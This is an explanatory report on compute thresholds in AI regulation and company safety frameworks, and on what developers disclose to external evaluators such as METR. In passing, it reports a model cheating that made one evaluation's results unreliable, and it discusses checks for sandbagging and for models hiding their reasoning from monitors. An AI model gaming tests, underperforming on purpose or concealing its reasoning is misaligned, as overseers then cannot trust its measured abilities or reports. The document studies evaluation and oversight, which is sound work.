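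In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote its rule so that a quick preliminary assessment decided whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a full assessment. A model qualified if automated tests in risky subjects showed a gain equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric. It also admitted then that it had finished one round of tests three days late under the old three-month rule.

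The time limit made up for a serious weakness in the compute trigger. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 for three models from 2024 and 2025. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. If AECI points represent about the same gain as points on the public index, which is uncertain, the ten-point gain corresponds to a sevenfold increase in effective compute. A developer that measured effective compute by loss would have reported almost no increase, so the fourfold trigger would not have applied. But eight months passed between the first and last releases, so the six-month limit would have required a new assessment anyway.

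Anthropic used the rule to justify lighter testing of Claude Opus 4.1, which came out less than three months after Opus 4. The system card states that the model met neither condition. Anyone can check the dates, but Anthropic did not publish the effective compute figure.

### What the companies use instead

OpenAI dropped the twofold trigger in April 2025, in the second version of its framework. That version covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples, none of which involves a compute figure, include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier, and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains.

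Google DeepMind replaced its sixfold compute trigger in February 2025 with "early warning" tests. Each test has an alert level set below the dangerous level to leave a safety buffer. The third version of its framework, from September 2025, requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

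Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must explain publicly how that model changes the latest report's analysis. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 no more capable overall than Fable 5, which mattered because the existing analysis could then still apply.

Applying the 2026 policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress still requires compute figures. Evaluators can't judge whether a doubled pace of progress is due to AI automating research without knowing how fast compute has grown, which METR learned from Anthropic's internal records.

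There were good reasons to abandon the old triggers. Effective compute is a poor measure of reinforcement learning, and a developer whose automated tests take few resources can run them on every model. But a developer can calculate a planned increase in compute before training starts, whereas it can judge a "material increase in performance" only once it has a model to test. Under a performance trigger, a model that underperforms would appear to need less testing. An outside evaluator will also find it harder to show that a company has misapplied a word like "significantly" than that it has miscalculated a factor of four.

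### The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

A developer may contest the presumption with evidence that its model is not among the most advanced despite its compute, but the developer remains bound by the rules unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds that include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and how many businesses use the model. It can change the threshold without new legislation.

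The developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will. According to the Act's preamble, companies plan their compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should estimate the compute before the main pretraining run begins. The notification for a large planned run could therefore arrive before training starts.

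The preamble also defines the compute to count as all computation intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under that definition, reinforcement learning counts in full, including the attempts that the model generates. Evaluating the finished model does not count, because the purpose is to measure capability. It is less certain whether to count the compute spent on building reward models, which grade attempts during reinforcement learning. In the 2025 essay with Google DeepMind, Epoch AI says that regulators leave it out, although the EU's wording seems broad enough to include it. That compute can be large, because a developer may generate and process millions of answers to train one reward model.

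The guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pretraining run as part of developing that same model. A company that releases five versions of one base model therefore has one model, and the compute for each version is added to the compute for the base.

A company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company does not know the original's training compute and cannot estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The Commission describes the one-third rule as indicative, so it may not hold in unusual cases.

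### The 10^26 thresholds in American state laws

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI made the figure of 10^26 operations familiar in American policy by requiring developers to report training runs above it to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since used the same figure in laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws.

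| Law | Compute threshold | Company size | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | No condition | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
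| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Main duties for large developers | Signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York has already opened registration for large developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

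California defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and the other two states followed its approach. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding model. Operations count equally regardless of their numerical precision. Many chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can roughly double its legal total on the same hardware in the same time.

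According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill in response to its opponents. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation. Unlike the Commission, California therefore cannot designate a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. A state department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

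The laws do not list all the compute that can contribute to a model's capabilities. California's definition names training runs and modifications but not synthetic data, so a developer could argue that compute used to generate training text does not count. For phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, so excluding it would lower the total by about a fifth.

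### Who receives the figure

The EU's notification goes to the Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The developer must also record the model's training compute in its technical documentation and give the documentation to the AI Office on request. The Act does not require the developer to disclose compute to companies building on the model. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may learn that a model is on the Commission's list without learning how much compute was used to train it.

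California has no equivalent requirement to report training compute. Developers must determine for themselves whether the law covers their models, and the transparency reports they must publish with new frontier models don't have to state the compute. Developers send reports to the state on serious incidents and on risks from internal use, but the California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public-records law.

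Neither the EU Act nor California's law entitles an external evaluator to know a model's total training compute. Illinois's auditors may eventually see this figure, since they would have trouble confirming which models the state's law covers without it. Outsiders also had no right to know the scale-up in compute used for the companies' own relative triggers.

### One lineage under several rules

A hypothetical developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain a base model and 3 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. It then distils the result into a smaller model with 100 billion active parameters. The student trains on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The teacher processes the same tokens to produce the next-token predictions that the student learns to match. This requires only the forward pass, but the teacher has four times as many active parameters, so it takes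 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the student's own training.

| Model | What the developer counts | Total (10^25 FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Pretraining | 8 | Yes | No |
| After reinforcement learning | Pretraining and weight updates | 9.2 | Yes | No |
| After reinforcement learning | Pretraining, weight updates and generated attempts | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled model | The student's own run | 0.6 | No | No |
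| Distilled model | Also the teacher's outputs | 1.4 | Yes | No |
| Distilled model | Also the teacher's training | 12.4 | Yes | Yes |

The EU rules are simple to apply to the first two models. The developer expects from the start to pass 10^25 FLOP, so it should notify the Commission around the time it finalises its plans. Reinforcement learning then adds to the same model's compute total and does not create a new model.

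Under California's law, the base model alone is below the threshold, and the model crosses it two thirds of the way through reinforcement learning. The developer might have duties before that, because the law covers anyone who has begun training a frontier model and intends to use enough compute. A developer that planned the full 11 × 10^25 operations from the start was a frontier developer during pretraining, while one that decided on reinforcement learning later became a frontier developer only when it made that decision, even though the base model is the same.

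The table assumes that weight updates account for 1.2 × 10^25 of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. A team that counted only those updates would wrongly conclude that no state law covered its model. California's definition includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, and a model can't do reinforcement learning without generating attempts, so the natural reading is that the compute used to generate them counts too.

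The answers change if a second company does the reinforcement learning on published weights. Its 3 × 10^25 FLOP is 37.5% of the original model's compute, so the company becomes responsible for a new model under the EU's one-third rule. If it counted only weight updates, the share would be 15% and the rule would not apply. The rule would also not apply if the original run took a little over 9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^25, a difference well within the 30% error the Commission allows.

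California's law may have a gap here. The finished model took 11 × 10^25 operations, so it seems to be a frontier model. But whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much compute that company has used or intends to use. The first company used 8 × 10^25 operations and the second used 3 × 10^25, so on a literal reading neither qualifies, and no one has to publish a report on the model. A court might read the definition differently to avoid that result.

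An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act* (SB 1047), dealt with modifications separately. It covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model if the extra training passed its own compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Its fine-tuning clause would not have applied in this example because the base model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and so was not a covered model.

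The distilled model is the hardest case. Under EU rules, it has its own training run and is probably a new model, so its developer has to decide what compute the run includes. The teacher's outputs resemble synthetic data, which the preamble counts, and adding the compute used to generate them takes the total past 10^25 FLOP. Also adding the compute used to train the teacher would take the total far past that threshold.

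Under California's definition, the student's total is probably 0.6 × 10^25 or 1.4 × 10^25, and neither makes it a frontier model. The answer could change if the developer instead made the small model by deleting parts of a large one and retraining what is left, as developers sometimes do. That model would inherit weights from a preceding model, so the law would apparently count all the large model's compute. Two small models with the same abilities could then have legal totals that differ by a factor of eight or more.

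New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The student model's own run would cost about $8 million on chips that deliver 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, so this clause would have covered the model. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

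Whether a model meets the old company triggers also depends on how compute is measured. Reinforcement learning increased total raw compute by a factor of 1.4, which is below all three triggers. The increase in effective compute could be far larger, since the gain from GPT-4o to o3 corresponded to a factor of about 80, well above all three. The distilled model used less compute than its teacher, so a trigger based on the ratio of raw compute would never require testing it.

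### Whether compute still picks out the risky models

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. This gave critics of compute thresholds new evidence. Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

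The figure includes reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified this after publication. It also quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less". In the same thread, Vladimir_Nesov points out that "most" allows for exceptions, and that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

If Anthropic counts compute as California does, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under SB 53. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models had passed 10^26 operations, but it would have to publish a report at release only for models above that threshold. Anthropic publishes system cards for its other models anyway. A less careful company with equally efficient methods could legally release a model as capable as one of those without publishing anything under that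 rule.

A model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more. By the 6ND rule, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU's threshold. The base model of DeepSeek's R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24, and reasoning training probably added about a fifth, so the total is less than half the threshold. R1 was still much stronger at mathematics and programming.

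Better methods make any fixed threshold less useful over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a sixth each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^25 in about 15 months. A regulator who wants to cover every model with that ability would have to keep lowering the threshold. But companies' budgets are also growing, so a regulator who wants to cover only the few most advanced models would have to keep raising it. Both can cite the same trend as proof that the current threshold is wrong because they want it to serve different purposes.

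*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that, by the end of 2028, the fixed thresholds would cover between 103 and 306 models at 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 at 10^26. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year, and would suit the EU's concern with the most advanced models better than a fixed number does. But applying it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which developers rarely publish, and Kaplan's statement suggests that outside estimates of it may be too high.

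The same uncertainty affects a dispute over federal law. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November to a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. Sacks said the cutoff was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27, and would burden smaller developers. By Kaplan's figures, which appeared four days later, the cutoff would be less than a factor of ten below most 2026 Claude models, much closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested. His objection about cost depends more on what the rule would require. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million at the chip price used above. A company that can afford this can also afford a few days of testing, but perhaps not a large compliance department.

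Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a poor measure of risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* proposes using it as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer examination, and basing decisions about safeguards on later tests. Compute suits this purpose because developers can calculate it easily in advance and a model's underperformance on tests doesn't lower it. Flagging some harmless models does little damage if the next step is a cheap test. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, which is a reason to have a low threshold and a way to add models below it. The EU's rules include both features, while California's include neither.

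The case for using a compute threshold as a filter also depends on whether developers can keep building capable models below it. According to the essay from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, regulators could handle steady progress in pretraining by updating the threshold from time to time. The essay describes the change in training methods as a harder problem, because nobody knows how much capability each kind of compute adds or how the kinds interact. Updating the threshold also can't account for abilities that a model gains from better tools after training.

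The stakes are higher for international agreements than for transparency laws. backslashN worries about proposals such as Plan A, which would publish algorithmic advances and rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 operations, more clusters are large enough, and a secret project is easier to hide. Vladimir_Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and training methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26. That is a guess. Fable 5's training compute is the figure that matters most for such an agreement, and Anthropic has not published it.

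### Capability, loss or company size instead

One alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. This avoids ranking R1 below Llama 3.1, but someone has to test every model after training to find out whether the rule covers it. A capability rule would also be subject to measurement problems, such as the cheating that made METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. If it were the only rule, developers would have a reason to test their models badly.

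OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to pass the next limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Loss reflects better methods, which raw compute does not. But Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 and a lower AECI score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own alignment risks. A cap on total compute would create the same incentive, though a weaker one, as long as reinforcement learning adds more capability per operation.

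Anthropic would combine several measures, including the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing the next model. Independent evaluators embedded in the company, with access to its internal work, would take part. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI improving itself, and a managed pace of development. These measures are closer to the actual risks than a FLOP count, but they are much harder to write into a statute that a court can enforce, and a company that refused to let evaluators in would be difficult to classify.

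Rules based on company size avoid the need to count operations for each model. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed attaching duties to companies with large AI research budgets. Whether such a rule applies doesn't depend on a company's training methods, which can change every few months, and one rule covers internal models, distilled models and abandoned projects. Research spending also includes the compute used for experiments, which a count of training runs leaves out. Kaplan's remark about research suggests that this compute is still scarce. The main risk is that the rule would miss a small company, or one that gets a powerful model by modifying published weights.

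California already combines both approaches, but keeps some of the weaknesses of each. Its full duties apply only to a company that has passed both the compute threshold and $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded start-up that trains a model with 10^27 operations but has no sales has only the lighter duties, and a company with billions in revenue has none if all its models stay just below 10^26. Requiring either condition instead of both would close these gaps, but would also cover some large companies whose models are harmless. Revenue is also an odd measure, because a company can spend heavily on training for years before it sells anything.

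California is reconsidering which companies and models its law should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) treats the law's scope as one of the main design choices left in implementing it. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) go beyond the current law. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training, and be able to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. The legislature would have to enact them. Testing throughout training would also need a schedule, and the simplest way to set one is still by number of operations.

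## What developers tell evaluators about compute and checkpoints

Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law gives external evaluators a right to a model's compute figures, so evaluators depend on what each developer agrees to tell them. Much of what the public knows about these agreements comes from METR, which describes its terms of access alongside its results.

### The record from GPT-4.5 to METR's work inside Anthropic

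Most of METR's evaluations with developers have covered a single model or pair of models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they were using internally. METR received the information in every row of this table.

| Date | Evaluation | Compute | Checkpoints and plans | Terms of publication |
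|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | No public figure | An earlier checkpoint, one week before release | METR published results on release day |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Answers about expected capabilities | Answers about training pressures | METR published a summary of the answers |
| August–October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | Scale-up estimate and some of the method | Evidence about early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic redacted the estimate; checklist answers stayed private |
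| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | One statement about effective compute | Two checkpoints; confidential information for the six-month projection | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| February–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Unredacted report | Details of changes since Opus 4.5 | Anthropic reviewed METR's text |
| February–March 2026 | Frontier Risk Report | Trends in the pace of progress | Each company's most capable internal models | Companies approved non-public facts, but not the report |
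| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None among the items METR lists | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, updated questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | No public figure | Ten business days of access before release | Summary in Anthropic's system card; METR approved the text |
| August–October 2026 | METR's work inside Anthropic | Training compute in each domain | Scores of internal models; forecasts for a future model | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

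Of the developers in the table, METR names only Anthropic as having given it compute estimates. In 2025 Anthropic supplied the scale-up in compute between models. In 2026 it also supplied training compute in each domain and metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a METR passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reports receiving access to the model and its raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and updated answers to the Frontier Risk Report questionnaire. The answers may have covered compute, but METR doesn't say so. A figure for the scale-up in compute would have been especially useful because cheating made the time horizon estimate so uncertain.

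Developers have disclosed the least about planned training. OpenAI gave METR confidential information that supported the assumptions behind its projection for Codex-Max, and Anthropic shared forecasts of a future model's metrics. Neither has published a training schedule, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR saw one.

The terms also affect what METR can say about training. METR did not need OpenAI's permission to publish the parts of its Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol reports that relied only on access or information that had since become public. Once a model was on sale, METR could therefore report its time horizon, but OpenAI could still block conclusions based on private training information. METR told readers of the Codex-Max report not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

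METR had more freedom in the Frontier Risk Report. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which non-public facts METR could use in the public report. The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

However, any company could have left the pilot silently before approving any information. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and says its need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. One reader commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," which seems right for a voluntary arrangement. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons would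 make it difficult to publish even approximate compute figures for the four companies side by side.

### Government testers and Apollo Research

Government testers and Apollo Research have mostly reported receiving models and details of safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo knew something about which snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 they had received, but an evaluator needs more than that to predict how later training will change a model.

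In September 2025, OpenAI described its work with British and American government testers. It gave the UK AI Security Institute prototype safeguards, "helpful-only" versions of the model and the written reasoning of a safety monitor to test ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received early access to look for security flaws. This access was generous for testing safeguards, but it did not include information about training compute. The US center has also tested DeepSeek's models by downloading their weights, which requires no information from the developer.

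Access for governments is voluntary too. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute for testing. In December, Anthropic told a parliamentary committee that it greatly valued its work with the institute. A developer can do both, since no rule obliges it to submit every model. The US government briefly had a stronger claim to compute figures under President Biden's reporting order, until President Trump revoked it.

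### How the assurance checklist works

METR learns about training mainly through the assurance checklist, and it assumes the checklist's statements are true when drawing its conclusions. METR used the checklist to evaluate GPT-5 in August 2025, then adapted it for Anthropic's pilot report and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The version for Anthropic contained ten main assumptions. For each, METR asked whether Anthropic could confirm it and requested a brief explanation. Five are especially relevant to training and checkpoints:

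- Anthropic had not trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant dangerous capability.
- The model had no surprising innovations that METR did not know about, such as learning during use or a scratchpad shared by many copies.
- Nothing in training was known to make the model's written reasoning misleadingly clear or innocent. In particular, Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour.
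- No checkpoint had shown signs of sandbagging at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected it.
- METR had all other information that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities.

None of the ten assumptions includes a FLOP count, a scale-up or a training schedule. The last one listed might cover an unusually large training run, but the developer has to decide whether researchers would consider that essential. METR therefore had to ask Anthropic separately how it had calculated effective compute.

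For Codex-Max, METR published its assumptions beside a summary of OpenAI's answers. To support the assumption that the model was not much better at sandbagging than its predecessors, OpenAI stated that measured capabilities matched the growth in effective compute. It also said it knew of no particular reason to think that GPT-5's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume. The reference to GPT-5 instead of Codex-Max may be a mistake, but taken literally, the answer supports a conclusion about Codex-Max only if the two models reason similarly.

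Other answers were open to interpretation. OpenAI said it had shared any tools or elicitation techniques known to "drastically" improve performance. A technique that lengthened the time horizon by half might not count as drastic, even though that would exceed the measured gain from GPT-5 to Codex-Max. METR could reduce this ambiguity by asking for the best score OpenAI had seen internally on a similar test and how it was obtained.

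### Checking the answers with staff

After seeing Anthropic's answers, METR tried to check them by asking to hold structured interviews with employees who had not read them. Anthropic posted an open call on its internal Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact them and other employees privately to arrange one-to-one conversations.

By October 2025, METR had managed to interview only one person. It found no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and Anthropic's answers. This is weak evidence, as a simple calculation shows. If a fraction q of the relevant staff know something that contradicts an answer, and would say so, the chance that n randomly chosen interviews reveal it is

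1 − (1 − q)^n

If each interview has a 30% chance of revealing the problem, five interviews have an 83% chance. But volunteers are not a random sample, and only a few people may know a fact about one training stage, which would make the chance per interview much lower. METR would learn more about compute from one engineer who kept the training records than from ten people on other teams.

METR also asked Anthropic to give its employees access to the checklist so that they could review the company's answers. This adds a second check, but it makes METR's staff interviews a weaker check if employees read the answers beforehand. The simplest solution is to hold the interviews first and circulate the answers afterwards.

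As a further check, METR asked whether any employee had raised a whistleblowing complaint about the risk report or the evidence behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the risk report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks or safeguards. This answer also came from the company, but an employee who knew it was false could have contradicted it.

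In its 2026 assessment at Anthropic, METR held more interviews and could compare what staff said with records of the company's actions. Interviews alone can show that a company is misreporting its employees' beliefs, but they are less likely to reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

### What a wrong answer would change

Honest mistakes are likely in a long checklist, and their consequences depend on which answer is wrong. If each of ten answers independently had a 95% chance of being right, about 40% of reviews would contain at least one wrong answer.

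| Wrong assurance | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|
| No training silently reduced a dangerous capability | The score understates what the model could do, and later forecasts start too low |
| No checkpoint showed sandbagging | The final model may have learned to hide it better |
| Nothing made the written reasoning misleading | A search of the transcripts says little about hidden intentions |
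| METR's access was enough to match the best internal performance | The measured time horizon is too short |
| Capabilities matched the growth in effective compute | The measurement stands, but it is harder to rule out hidden ability |

Anthropic's mistake about training pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning in the 2025 review belongs in the third row. METR then cited that pressure in a "significant" objection that the model could have learned to pursue a bad goal without writing about it. METR only "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low, because the model had limited abilities and earlier models provided some reassurance.

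In that case, a wrong answer weakened one part of the argument but did not overturn the conclusion. The same mistake could matter much more for a model that can complete long tasks reliably. Evaluators could no longer also rely on the model's weak ability, so their argument would depend more on the evidence from its written reasoning.

If a developer understates the growth in compute, a model that is hiding its abilities looks normal, while overstating the growth hides improvements in the developer's methods, including any that came from AI. Evaluators therefore have to consider which conclusion an error in the compute figure would favour.

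Small errors in compute matter less, because capability depends on the logarithm of effective compute. In the earlier illustration of Anthropic's doubled pace, raw compute grew fourfold a year, and methods had to improve 2.8 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. If raw compute actually grew eightfold, that figure falls only to 2.4. A twofold error would hardly change the conclusion about acceleration, but it could easily change whether a model falls under a compute threshold.

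Deliberate deception is harder to guard against because the same company supplies all the answers, and a company willing to give one false answer would probably make the others agree with it. METR's conclusions about Codex-Max and Opus 4 therefore apply only if each developer was honest and had checked its records carefully.

### What the public can read

System cards usually describe the kinds of training data but give few numbers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 gives a data cutoff of March 2025 and lists sources such as public web pages, licensed data and text from paid contractors. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 describes broad types of data and says the company trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Neither card gives the number of operations or chips used in training, or how long the training run took.

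Some developers of downloadable models publish much more. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 reports 39.3 million GPU-hours of training for the whole family. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, along with 14.8 trillion training tokens and 37 billion active parameters. Anyone can use the last two figures to calculate the model's pretraining compute. These disclosures show that a developer can publish its compute and still compete, but the companies with the most advanced models might lose something by doing the same.

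The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard from academic researchers, found that disclosure worsened in 2025. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, partly because the researchers changed their questions and the companies they covered. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training compute was among the subjects companies were least open about. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about energy use, carbon emissions or water use. Energy figures would have given readers an indirect indication of compute.

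EU officials can obtain much more information than the public. The AI Act requires technical documentation that covers a model's compute, architecture, parameter count, training methods, data, training time and energy use. The transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice includes a form for this documentation, with entries for any earlier model that the new one modifies and for evidence of the model's identity, such as a secure hash (a fingerprint of the weights). Developers that follow the code keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release.

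External evaluators could answer several questions about compute and lineage if they could see those records. But the records describe a model that the developer is placing on the market. An evaluator who wants to forecast the next model needs the plan for future training.

### What Anthropic redacted in November 2026

Companies say they keep training details secret to protect themselves from competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. The company says it instead gives evaluators deep access so the evaluators can share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

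METR accepted this argument for the 2025 pilot report. Anthropic asked METR to comment on the scope of its redactions, the reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and transparency, and whether the redactions affected any disagreement. The redactions concerned how Anthropic filtered data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred. METR thought that publishing the missing details would have done little for transparency or safety and might have done harm.

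The redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* were much more important. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the key evidence behind them.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders would need similar information to distinguish the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

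Publishing everything might not have settled the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. But this is also a reason for more people to examine the evidence, because conclusions drawn from ambiguous evidence depend more on who analyses it.

Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between improving capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject. METR disclosed the change, and also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

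A public summary can omit important information without stating anything false, as a related case shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered Anthropic's August report, and METR had access to a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called an overall factor above two plausible.

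METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy had a threshold at two. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

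Redaction notes also do not cover information that a developer never put in the document. METR (2026) had no specific redactions to comment on in its updated review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, although the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

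### The dispute over who should see the evidence

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to provide the unredacted assessment or the missing information. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

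Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne acknowledged the case against publishing the information but argued that it did not prevent Anthropic from showing the evidence to a parliamentary committee. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Anthropic's argument has some force even from a safety perspective. If a redacted method would let competitors train stronger models sooner, publishing it could speed up the race that the company says it wants to slow down. But the argument is much weaker for a rough compute total than for a training recipe, because an engineer who knows that a competitor used 5 × 10^25 FLOP still does not know how to get the same result. Anthropic evidently considers some compute information safe to release, since Kaplan's statement that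 most 2026 Claude models fell below 10^26 operations appeared on the day the company refused the committee's request.

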